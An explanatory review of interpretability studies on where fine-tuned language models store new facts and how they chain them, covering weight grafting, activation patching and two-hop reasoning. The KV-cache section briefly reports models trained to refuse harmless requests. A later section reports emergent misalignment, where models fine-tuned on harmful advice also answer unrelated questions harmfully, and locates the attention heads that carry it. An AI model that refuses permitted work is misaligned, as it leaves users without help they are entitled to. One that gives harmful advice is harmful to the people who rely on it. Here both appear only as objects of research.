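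With suitable settings, the other three models could also name the reshuffled animals. Their grafts transferred the original animals as well, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that these models memorise more.

### Separate functions in shared weights

The grafting result suggests that a model's mechanism for drawing a conclusion can be independent of the particular facts learned with it. The same weight change worked for people in new cities when it was simply added to the model's weights. This fits the claim that components which already turn cities into languages can do so for John Doe without changing. But it doesn't follow that the facts and the mechanism are in different components.

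To see why, take a single matrix W and two input vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, k for "Grace Miller" and c for "Cairo". Suppose that learning her city adds ukᵀ to the matrix, where u is an output that represents Cairo, and that learning about animals adds vcᵀ, where v represents the zebra. The new matrix is

W′ = W + ukᵀ + vcᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by k gives Wk + u, and multiplying it by c gives Wc + v. Each change affects the output only for its own input, so we could transplant either one without the other, although they share a matrix. This one block couldn't perform both steps for a single question, because the output for Cairo is available only after the block has finished. But if several layers each held some of both changes, an earlier layer could supply the city and a later one the animal.

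Feng and colleagues transplanted the change to the whole model at once, so their experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the two changes are in separate places. Their component scores for the transplanted mechanism provide only weak evidence on this question, because the correlations reported earlier were small.

The transplanted weight change was also narrow. It had to cover only twenty cities, so it may amount to a table that links each city to its animal. OLMo-7b could already chain facts before this training, and that general ability may have made the new table easy to use. The mechanism that maps Tokyo to "Japanese" formed at some point during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and no two checkpoints differ only in that mechanism.

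### Swapping weights token by token

The grafts described so far apply the same mixture of weights throughout the prompt. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the mixture vary from one token to the next. They write the mask as γ_c(t), where c is a component and t a token position:

weights of c at position t = fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1, base weights if γ_c(t) = 0

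In their method, c can be a single matrix inside a head or block. For example, a mask could select the fine-tuned MLP blocks at the tokens "John Doe" and the base weights everywhere else.

This is possible because a transformer of this kind can process a prompt one token at a time. At each position, the attention heads compute vectors called keys and values, which later positions use to find and copy information. For each token, Nief and colleagues load the chosen mixture of weights, run the model, save the keys and values in a cache, and restore the base weights. If they use the fine-tuned weights only at "John Doe", the model processes the rest of the prompt with base weights, but its attention heads at later positions can still read the keys and values that the fine-tuned weights produced at his name.

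Grafting tests whether the change to a component matters, because it leaves the running vector in place and changes only what the component does with it. Activation patching replaces the running vector itself. Suppose we copy the base model's running vector into the fine-tuned model at the last token, halfway through the layers. This erases everything the fine-tuned model had computed there, including whatever its attention heads had already brought from the name. The later layers still run with fine-tuned weights, so they may retrieve the fact again. If the answer disappears, we can't tell whether a component at that point was retrieving the fact or just passing it on.

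A mask can also include two components whose changes help only when combined, which the single-component scores miss. But the number of possible masks doubles with every matrix and position a researcher might include. Nief and colleagues tried only a small fraction of them and note that they may have missed other ways for a model to retrieve a fact.

### Two routes to a new fact

The researchers fine-tuned four small models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 1.1 (2 billion), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and Pythia (2.8 billion). The facts were about which actors appeared together in a film. One dataset had real actors in invented films, another had invented actors in invented films, and a third had real films with their casts shuffled, so that the model had to overwrite what it knew. Each dataset had 1,000 films. For each film, the researchers filled in ten templates, five written like short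 articles and five written mostly as questions and answers.

In the main test, the model continues a sentence such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counts as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers first swapped all the weights at some positions and none at others.

| Where the model uses fine-tuned weights | Result |
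|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned model, in all four models |
| Everywhere except those positions | Near zero in all four, like the base model |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name only | Some accuracy in some cases, apparently most in GPT-2 XL |
| Everywhere except the last token | Near zero in three models, much better in GPT-2 XL |

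Nief and colleagues conclude that the model can retrieve a new fact by two routes. In *enrichment*, the model adds the fact to the running vector while it processes the actor's name, and base weights at the end of the sentence can then read it. In *recall*, base weights process the name without adding the new fact, but fine-tuned weights at the last token identify the actor and retrieve the co-star just before the model answers.

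The first two rows show that changes at these two positions are jointly sufficient and that the model needs at least one of them. The second row is not very surprising for this sentence, because the only words besides the name and the last token are "starred in a movie", which don't identify the actor. However, the results were similar for a longer prompt ("Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named"). That prompt also separates the last token from the words that describe the relation, so the model seems to recall the fact at the last token because it has to answer there, not because the token is a word like "with".

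Either route can be sufficient, but not in every model. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, leaving out the fine-tuned weights at the last token reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even with fine-tuned weights everywhere else, so these three models depended heavily on recall. Nief and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL can also extract the fact from the enriched name at tokens between the name and the end of the sentence, then pass it on. They suggest that newer models recall more easily because their attention mechanisms are more expressive, but the four models differ in too many ways for the experiment to show this.

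The score is also lenient, because it counts an answer as correct if the right name is among the five most likely tokens. Nief and colleagues list the ten most likely tokens for five random Gemma examples that used fine-tuned weights only at the last token. The right name was in the top five in four of them but came first in only one. In another, the model gave "John" a probability of 0.901 and the right name, "Uta", 0.008. They chose this cutoff because a grafted model often gives a high probability to "the" or to another way of splitting the same name into tokens. The overall pattern stayed the same when they counted only the top token or allowed more than five, but each route on its own looked weaker when only the top token counted.

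The routes may also be stronger in these models than they would be after more ordinary training. The models were trained on about 8,000 examples in batches of four for ten passes, or up to 20,000 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00002. Feng and colleagues used at most 24 updates, at about a seventh of that learning rate, to teach OLMo-7b the twenty facts behind each of their component maps. When Nief and colleagues cut their learning rate to a tenth of its original value and mixed in 10,000 examples of other text, the two routes still worked together, but each did worse by itself.

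The results were similar in a more natural test, where the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty films released after the model, with five rephrased versions of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights at the name and the last token came close to the fully fine-tuned model, and using them everywhere else did no better than the base model. But using them at only one of those two positions worked poorly enough that the researchers also report whether the right name was among the model's top 50 predictions.

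### Which matrices recall the fact

Nief and colleagues then examined the parts of the recall route. An attention head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, the value matrix determines what it reads from them, and the output matrix determines what it writes into the running vector. Swapping these matrices separately can show whether a late head learned which tokens to attend to or learned the fact itself. The scores of Feng and colleagues did not settle this question.

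Transplanting weight changes required two fine-tuned models that differed only in whether they had learned the fact. The paper used the reversal curse to create them. This is the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" generally can't complete "B starred with", even though the first implies the second. The *task model* was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, such as Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett. The *relation model* was trained on both orders. When asked about Josh Hartnett's co-star, both models can identify the kind of question, but only the relation model has learned the answer.

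The researchers ran the task model and swapped in parts of the relation model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, swapping in only the output matrices and MLP blocks worked nearly as well as swapping in all the attention matrices and MLP blocks. The output matrices and MLP blocks in the last quarter of the layers were enough to recover most of the accuracy. Without the output matrices, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The query, key and value matrices made little difference as long as both models had trained on sentences of the same form.

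This supports the idea that attention heads store some of a new fact, since the useful change was in what the heads write rather than in how they attend to the right actor. The evidence covers only two of the four models, because recall in GPT-2 XL and Pythia was too weak. The fact is also unusual because the task model had already learned that Tom Cruise starred with Josh Hartnett. The comparison therefore isolates what it takes to learn the pair in the other direction, and a completely new pair might change other matrices too.

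A further experiment combined weights from three models. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, it used the relation model's output matrices and MLP blocks with the task model's other attention matrices. It used the base model for most of the rest. This recovered much of the accuracy, but only if the task model's attention was also used at the first actor's name. So the name has to pass through weights that have learned the form of the question, even if they haven't learned this answer.

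That is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for Gemma, where using fine-tuned weights only at the last token gave 53% and the name passed through base weights. But the earlier test used the relation model's weights in every layer at the last token, whereas the later one used them only in the upper half. The relation model's lower layers may be able to compensate for a name processed with base weights.

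The results also help explain a disagreement with earlier research. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that disabling attention damaged factual recall more than disabling MLP blocks. But disabling attention removes both what a head learned from the new facts and its general ability to bring information to the last token. Nief and colleagues removed only what the model learned from the new facts, which is closer to the comparison we need.

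Both groups separated facts from machinery. Feng and colleagues added the machinery for an invented relation to a model that already had the facts, while Nief and colleagues added the weights for particular facts to a model that could already handle the question. But the machinery in the first experiment converts a retrieved city into an animal, while in the second it only helps retrieve an answer stated in the training text.

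### What one-hop retrieval implies for chaining

The movie questions need only one hop. The model can link Brad Pitt directly to his co-star without going through the film, because several of the training templates name both actors but not the film. One such template is "A new movie stars" followed by the two names. Nief and colleagues say they tested only the single-hop setting and call multi-hop questions a natural next step. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on how models chain facts, through evidence about where in the model and when a new fact becomes available.

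Suppose fine-tuning teaches the base model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, through both enrichment and recall. Enrichment makes Tokyo available at his name, and if this happens early enough, later layers can take the second hop from Tokyo to "Japanese". Recall in the last quarter of the layers retrieves Tokyo at the end of the sentence, where few layers remain to use it. A model that relied on recall could therefore output the city where John Doe lives but not the language people speak there. Late recall would be enough to retrieve the new mayor of Tokyo, provided that the model had already linked the Senso-ji temple in the question to Tokyo.

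This agrees with the component maps of OLMo-7b and with its poor results on languages when only its last eight layers were trained. But the movie experiments didn't include OLMo-7b, and we can't infer how Gemma 1.1 and Llama 3.2 1B would do on two-hop questions from their heavy reliance on recall. Larger models from both families could chain new first-hop facts in Feng and colleagues' tests.

Token-by-token grafting could test the connection directly. A researcher would fine-tune a model on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then run it on "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", using the new weights only at the tokens "John Doe" and the base weights everywhere else. If the model still answered "Japanese", no component at the last token would have needed new weights. If it answered "Japanese" only when the last token also used the new weights, training must have changed something there that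 the second hop needs, even though no training sentence mentioned a language.

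## Copying activations between models and between layers

Researchers have used activation patching to copy activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, and from one layer to another within a fine-tuned model. Patching does not change the models' weights.

If a failing run then outputs "Japanese", the copied activation supplied something the run was missing, which could be the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the finished answer, or only a cue that makes the model retrieve a fact it had already stored. These experiments are hard to interpret because the output is the same in all three cases.

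### The same heads before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced *cross-model activation patching* in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They ran two models on the same prompt and copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from one model into the other. They compared the base model, Llama 7B, with three fine-tuned versions.

The task was to keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt lists seven objects, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, which had nothing to do with boxes, raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%.

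To find out why, Prakash and colleagues first looked for the heads the base model uses. They started with the 90 heads that had the largest effects and dropped those contributing less than 1%, which left 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. Some of these detect where in the list the right box appears, and others carry that position to the end of the prompt. Another 40, which the researchers call value fetchers, use the position to find the object and copy it into the output.

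They then ran all four models with these 72 heads and the MLP blocks unchanged, and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Faithfulness is the reduced model's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Only the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
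| Goat 7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% at most, so the fine-tuned models still rely on the base model's circuit. But a faithfulness of 0.89 mostly reflects what Llama could do before fine-tuning. Goat gained 16 percentage points from its training, and the 72 heads alone kept only 7 of them, so more than half of the improvement depended on other heads.

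When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads. Goat's circuit includes 54 of the original 72 in the same roles, whereas a random selection of the same size would include about four. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit, but this is less certain than the overlap because they began the new searches with 200 heads instead of 90, which alone could have produced larger circuits. The base model also reached 77% with only the heads in Goat's circuit, better than with all its heads, so many of the "added" heads may have been useful for the task before fine-tuning.

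Finally, they copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama. Copying the outputs of the value fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and copying those of the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. Llama's later layers used the copied outputs without any adjustment, so fine-tuning had not put this information into a form that Llama couldn't use.

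Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally changing them. However, every fact in their task is in the prompt. To answer "apple", the model only has to find the right word there, and no training could have stored the contents of box F, which differ from one prompt to the next. John Doe's city isn't in the question about his language, so the model has to get it from its weights. The arithmetic training improved a procedure and didn't add any facts that the procedure needed. The study therefore supports the idea that existing mechanisms survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't address where fine-tuning would store a new address.

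### Where a change appears and where training made it

Even for procedures, copying an activation doesn't show which weights changed. Suppose training changes only component 1 in the earlier toy chain. Copying component 2's output from the new network into the old one still produces the whole improvement, even though component 2's weights didn't change.

The value fetchers are in a similar position to component 2. They act directly on the output, so copying their activations also passes on any improvement from earlier heads or MLP blocks.

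In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to activation patching in general. They replaced the weights of single heads and single MLP units, much as the informative score does, and compared the results with those of copying activations. They studied instruction following, and measured whether each replacement moved the base model's running vector towards the state that the fine-tuned model enters when it receives an instruction. Replacing weights identified components in shallow layers as the likely source of the change. Copying activations also identified heads in the middle layers, which gather signals from earlier components and pass them on.

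The same limit applies to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), which compares models that independently learned similar behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. All three also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir then copied the output of each head into the base model and measured how far this moved the running vector at layer 23 in the direction associated with harmful answers.

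Three of the five highest-scoring heads were the same in all three models. The top heads were all in layers 17 to 22, but this overlap would be very unlikely by chance even among the 96 heads in those layers. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the same heads' outputs in the base model reduced the share of harmful answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

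The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, they recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. These tests used only nine prompts, but they suggest that the base model's structure influences which heads carry a newly trained behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir note that the copied outputs include the effects of changes earlier in the model, so the weight changes that matter aren't necessarily in the shared heads.

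Copying activations from a fine-tuned model seems to transfer some learned changes but not others. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), Loos and Eberle let a base model answer a prompt while its attention heads read the keys and values that a fine-tuned model had computed for that prompt. They tested 12 kinds of training on three models. If the fine-tuned model had learned to reply in German or to refuse harmless requests, the base model generally did the same. If it had learned to extract records from a text or to parse commands, the base model generally couldn't. When a fine-tuned model instead read the base model's keys and values, it mostly lost its new habits but often kept its new skills.

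None of the 12 kinds of training was used to test whether a model could recall a new fact. If a model has learned that John Doe's address is in Tokyo, the result of copying its activations into the base model should depend on which of Nief and colleagues' two routes it uses. The copied keys and values would carry Tokyo into the base model if the fine-tuned model adds that information at his name (enrichment), but not if it recalls it at the last token.

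### Patching facts that training has stored

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) came closer to the question of new facts in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They trained four small models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that contradicted each other on one point, such as which university the person attended. For each model, the researchers also trained a reference copy without the second biography in each contradictory pair.

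They then selected cases where the first model gave the answer from the second biography, which the reference copy had never seen. They copied attention outputs from the reference copy into these runs and counted how often the answer switched to the other university. Copying the output of the best single layer, which was always one of the last few, worked in 21% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 59% to 67% in the other models. Copying 30 heads, chosen separately for each person, raised the success rates to between 68% and 98%.

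The late position agrees with Nief and colleagues' finding that late components can retrieve a new fact just before the answer. But Pham and colleagues chose the heads by how strongly each pushed the output towards a particular university. As with the value fetchers, copying such heads may transfer an answer that other components had already retrieved. Pham and colleagues also left the MLP blocks largely unexamined. Their questions need only one hop, so late retrieval is enough to answer them.

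Results were weaker with real people and events, where copying 30 heads changed between 35% and 61% of the answers. Pham and colleagues attribute this partly to the original training data, where the competing answers had already appeared in many contexts. Facts about invented people are easier to locate, and nearly all the other evidence on new facts also involves invented people.

### Moving a fact to another layer

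If a model has stored a new fact but can't chain it, the fact may be present in the wrong layer. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested this with *self-patching*, which moves a vector between layers of a single fine-tuned model:

1. Run the model on a two-hop question and save the running vector at the starting entity after layer s.
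2. Run the model on the same question again, and replace the vector after layer t with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers work as normal, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every combination of s and t.

Back-patching only moves vectors to earlier layers, whereas self-patching also moves them to later ones, which skips the layers in between. The results form a square map with one cell for each pair of layers. The patch changes nothing on the diagonal, where s = t.

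The facts came from databases about medicine and academic publishing. For example, the model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryos. Both hops were new, unlike in the John Doe example, and the base models had known at most 6% of the individual facts.

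Dai and colleagues call the difference between recalling facts and chaining them the *knowing–using gap*. The gap includes both a difference in final accuracy and a delay. When they trained models with LoRA on the facts behind one question at a time, the models could recall the facts after about 10 passes through the training data. Only about a third of the runs ended with a correct answer to the two-hop question, and those that learned to answer it reliably needed about five or six more passes.

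The maps from successive passes suggest what happens during the delay. Before the model had memorised the facts, moving vectors between layers rarely helped. Around the time it could recall them, moving vectors began to produce the right answer in some cells away from the diagonal. In successful runs, this region spread until it reached the diagonal and the model could answer without the intervention, but in failed runs it stopped before reaching it.

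Such cells appeared early in most of the runs that eventually succeeded. As soon as the facts were memorised, at least one patch fully restored the answer in 73% of 26 such runs with Llama 3.1 8B and 63% of 43 with Qwen2.5 7B. Without a patch, the models could answer at that point in only 12% and 5% of these runs, respectively.

Dai and colleagues think the spread stops because training has little error left to correct once the model can recall its facts. The earlier experiments with frozen layers suggested the same explanation.

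### The size of the gain

For their main test, Dai and colleagues trained six models on 1,000 facts at a time. Recall was at least 97% in every case, but accuracy on two-hop questions was only 5% to 18%. The best patch raised that accuracy to between 18% and 54%. The table shows results on the medical facts for the four models for which they also report a control patch.

| Model | Recall | Two-hop, no patch | Vector from an unrelated question | Written reasoning | Best patch |
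|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 15.0% | 13.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 18.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 19.4% | 39.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 20.7% | not reported | 40.4% |

The best patch scored far higher than either control, but the comparison is uneven. Dai and colleagues counted a question as solved if *any* pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 28 layers has 784 pairs, and Qwen2.5 3B, with 36 layers, has 1,296. In the control that used a vector from an unrelated question, the vector went only into the layer it came from, which allowed just 28 or 36 attempts.

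The difference could be large. If a patch that carries nothing useful had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, 28 independent attempts would solve 2.8% of the questions and 784 would solve 54%. Real attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so luck accounts for much less than this. But the unrelated vector achieved between a sixth and almost a third of the best patch's gain with a small fraction of the attempts.

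Other results suggest that the search alone doesn't explain the gain. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5 7B had memorised the facts but never learned to chain them, patching at the starting entity solved 64% of the questions, compared with 14% for patching at a random position. If the search was equally wide at both positions, 14% is a rough estimate of the share of questions that searching alone can solve.

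In Qwen2.5 3B, they also tried taking the vector from the simple recall question instead of the two-hop question. Largely the same pairs of layers worked well (a correlation of 0.80), which wouldn't happen if the successes were random. The estimate would be cleaner if they chose one pair of layers on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, and did the same for unrelated vectors.

The comparison with written reasoning has the opposite problem. The model had one attempt to write out both steps, and Dai and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it lacked the label "Answer:", so the test may have missed some correct reasoning. On easier questions that asked what two entities have in common, requiring written steps lowered accuracy from just under 80% to between 24% and 40%. On two-hop questions, written reasoning helped larger models more, and in the largest of the three Qwen models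 it came within about 11 points of the best patch.

Patching worked best when the target layers were in the middle of the model and the source layers were either early or late. The idea that facts arrive too late does not fully explain this pattern, because moving a vector from an early layer to a middle one reduces how much the model processes the starting entity. Dai and colleagues take this to mean that the model stores the fact in both early and late layers, but not in a form that the middle layers can use.

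### Training the layers to agree

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method that needs no patch when the model answers. It penalises the model if its representation of the starting entity halfway through the layers differs from the one three-quarters of the way through:

loss = prediction error + λ · ‖h_half − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_half and h_late are the running vectors at those two depths, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats h_late as fixed, so the penalty can change only the layers up to the halfway point. The researchers call the method *layer-wise representation self-distillation* because the later layer is the teacher for the earlier one. The training data contains only single facts and no two-hop questions.

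With λ = 1, two-hop accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5 3B. In the two Llama 3.2 models, it rose from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Recall stayed at about 98%. Each of the four models did better with the penalty in all three repetitions of the training.

These gains are much smaller than those from the best patch (9 points versus 43 in Qwen2.5 3B), but they are better evidence that the arrangement of information across layers matters. The researchers chose the two depths in a pilot with Qwen2.5 3B and kept them for the other models, so searching over hundreds of layer pairs could not have inflated those models' results. Applying the penalty to the words just before the starting entity had no effect.

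These results are weaker evidence about where the fact was stored. In the pilot, ordinary fine-tuning gave 10.2%. Adding a penalty that pulled layer 11 towards layer 18 raised this to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. If the penalty worked by making a fact from the later layer available earlier, pulling in the opposite direction should not have helped as much. The early layer may also have held a usable version of the fact, as the maps suggest. Or making the two layers similar may have helped later components read the starting entity, wherever the fact was stored.

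### A state from the wrong fact

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how a patch can restore an answer without containing it. They trained Pythia 410M on sentences about the capitals of invented countries, such as "The capital of X is Y". Afterwards, the model almost always completed "The capital of X is" correctly, but it never correctly completed the list-style prompt "- Capital of X:".

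Jang and colleagues focused on the running vector at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. They copied it from the prompt that worked into the one that failed. Copying the state at layer 4 from the same country's prompt raised the share of correct answers from 0% to 96.3%.

Copying in a *different* country's state worked almost as well, so although this looks like a fact being restored, it may not be. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model generated the capital of the country named in the failing prompt.

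| Where the copied state came from | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same country's capital | 94.8% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| A different country's capital | 94.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| A prompt about a currency | 94.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| A random vector of the same length | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The copied state must have helped the later layers look up the right capital, since a state from a prompt about another country can't have supplied it. The model already had that fact in its weights, and the country's name was still in the prompt. At layer 0, copying the state just replaces the colon with the word "is". By layer 6, a state from a sentence about the weather no longer helps, so the useful signal has become more specific than the word "is", but it still isn't specific to one country or even to capitals.

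Copying the vector at the country's name instead of the last token restored nothing in any layer tested. When Jang and colleagues put the state from the list prompt into the prompt that normally works, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 2.3%. This changed only how the model retrieved the fact, but a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the fact had been erased.

The contrast was just as clear in Pythia 1.4B, where a state from a different fact worked as well at layer 4 as one from the same fact. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the list prompt worked 60% of the time without a patch and almost 100% of the time with a state from either the same fact or a different one. These tests used only one-hop questions and covered only the first few layers. In a later layer, after the model has retrieved a capital, a state from a different country would presumably carry the wrong capital.

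### What this means for self-patching

Dai and colleagues also copied vectors from unrelated questions and found much smaller gains. Their test is not equivalent to this control, because they copied the vectors into the position of the starting entity. Replacing the vector at "John Doe" with the one for somebody else may leave the later layers without information about whom the question concerns. Such a patch would probably fail even if the successful patches had worked only by improving retrieval. Jang and colleagues changed the state at the last token and left the name alone, so a state from another fact could still help.

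The results with unrelated vectors therefore show that disturbing the model isn't enough, and that the copied vector has to identify the right entity. The copied vector may still not contain the newly learned fact. A vector moved from layer 6 to layer 14 might carry "John Doe, who lives in Tokyo", or only "John Doe" in a form that lets the later layers find Tokyo more easily.

Combining self-patching with cross-model patching could distinguish between these possibilities. The base model has never learned John Doe's address, so its vector at his name can't contain the address. If copying the base model's layer 6 vector into layer 14 of the fine-tuned model also produced "Japanese", the patch would be helping the fine-tuned model retrieve the address rather than supplying it.

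The reverse test is to copy the fine-tuned model's vector at the name into the base model, whose weights don't contain the address. If the base model then answered "Japanese", the vector must have contained his city, or at least something that points to Japan. Questions about the city's mayor and best-known landmarks, with the same vector copied in, would help to distinguish these cases, since a vector that represents Tokyo should produce answers about Tokyo. The test with dynamic weight grafting proposed earlier would be nearly equivalent.

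### Learning how to retrieve

If retrieval is partly separate from the facts, a model should be able to learn the facts and how to retrieve them at different times. Jang and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Pythia 410M on one set of capitals and then on another. For the first set, one copy saw only plain statements, while the other saw each fact in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both copies then saw the same statements for the second set.

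Both copies then almost always gave the new capitals correctly when the prompt was a statement. On the list prompt, which was not used to train either copy, the copy with varied earlier training answered 97.7% correctly and the other 0%. The earlier training also helped when its facts were false or irrelevant. Accuracy on the list prompt was 63.9% after training on wrong capitals first and 90.0% after training on currencies first.

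Comparing base models with versions trained further, for example as assistants, supports the same conclusion. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether statements were true, including statements that contained a negation. A simple classifier could identify the true statements from any model's internal state with almost perfect accuracy, but several base models answered badly until they were trained further. Laubrock copied internal states between versions of four of the models. From the middle layers onwards, copying the states at the tokens *after* the statement transferred the improvement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model. The further training had mostly improved how the models used information that they already represented.

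The model's state while it learns a fact matters too. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues trained on the same plain statements but shifted the context state at layer 4 towards the states that other kinds of prompt produce. They calculated the shift from other facts and switched it off after training. The shift was not based on the prompt "The capital of X:", but the model could then complete that prompt in 94.3% of cases. Ordinary training on the same sentences gave 2.4%, and training on them with a random shift gave 10.0%.

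## Training experiments on when new facts combine

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal shared machinery only if the fine-tuned model combines its new facts with other facts. OLMo-7b did this well, but in several other experiments, models learned new facts almost perfectly and couldn't chain them at all. The researchers controlled what the models had read by fine-tuning them on invented facts or by training small transformers from scratch. Most of these experiments don't examine weight changes, but they show which new facts a model can use, and therefore when there is reuse to explain.

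### Two new facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented characters. For example, they trained the models on the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The study first appeared as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and some researchers still use that name for its main result.

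The data contained 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the models also trained on the two-hop question and its answer, to encourage them to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained only on the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings. Afterwards, the models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without written reasoning, none of the four models did better than chance.

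Strict scoring alone does not explain this result. Balesni and colleagues also measured how probable the correct answers were in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and they were about as probable as answers taken at random from other questions. A measure based on ranks would probably have detected nothing either.

One possible cause is that the models stored the two facts in the wrong order, with the second hop in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues point out that random placement would put the facts in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. To test this cause directly, they trained layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first-hop facts, layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts and all layers on the two-hop questions, then repeated the cycle. The model still failed. However, the new second-hop facts in OLMo-7b were most useful in the last eight of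 its 32 layers, and the layers trained on second-hop facts here stop just before that point. The second-hop facts may still have been stored too early, although the last stage of training could change every layer.

In another attempt, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 at the end of the phrase that describes it. The model learned to do so for the training questions but not for the test questions.

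### One new fact and one old one

The results changed when the model had learned the second fact before fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked about the language's creator or release year. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 facts, covering 63 kinds of question. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered roughly 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. If it answered correctly only when it could recall both facts, it combined about 30% of those pairs (0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31).

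This supports Feng and colleagues' finding with many more kinds of fact and a stricter measure. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining. But the new fact was the first hop in all 17 sets, so they did not test new facts in the second hop, such as a new mayor of Tokyo.

Llama 3 8B also scored above zero with two new facts when both appeared in the same training document or both were in the prompt. The result for shared documents may not involve chaining, because when "Showing" comes after "Russ" in the same text, training can link the two names directly, without going through Hay. A test of John Doe's address would have the same flaw if the document that placed him in Tokyo also mentioned Japanese.

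### Learning to chain from scratch

Fine-tuning experiments can't show what a model was trained to do during pretraining. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer only on invented facts. They generated 40,000 random facts, each linking one of 2,000 entities to another through one of 200 relations. A two-hop query gives an entity and two relations, as in "John Doe, city, language", and the model must predict the final entity.

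Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 40,000 single facts. They also trained it on many two-hop queries with their answers, built from only 95% of the facts. We call that 95% the *practised* facts and the remaining 5% the *plain* facts. The test queries were combinations that the model hadn't seen.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of the new queries about practised facts. It approached perfect accuracy on these queries only after around 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement called grokking. On queries that combined two plain facts, the model still scored zero after two million steps.

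Wang and colleagues explain both results by how many facts the model has to store. If φ is the number of two-hop training examples per practised fact, then

memorising every answer: 40,000 + 38,000 φ facts

chaining: at most 2 × 40,000 facts

With φ = 7.2, memorising requires storing 313,600 facts, while chaining requires at most 80,000. Training also penalises large weights, which gradually favours chaining because it stores less. A higher φ should therefore speed up the change from memorising to chaining, and it did. With φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training data.

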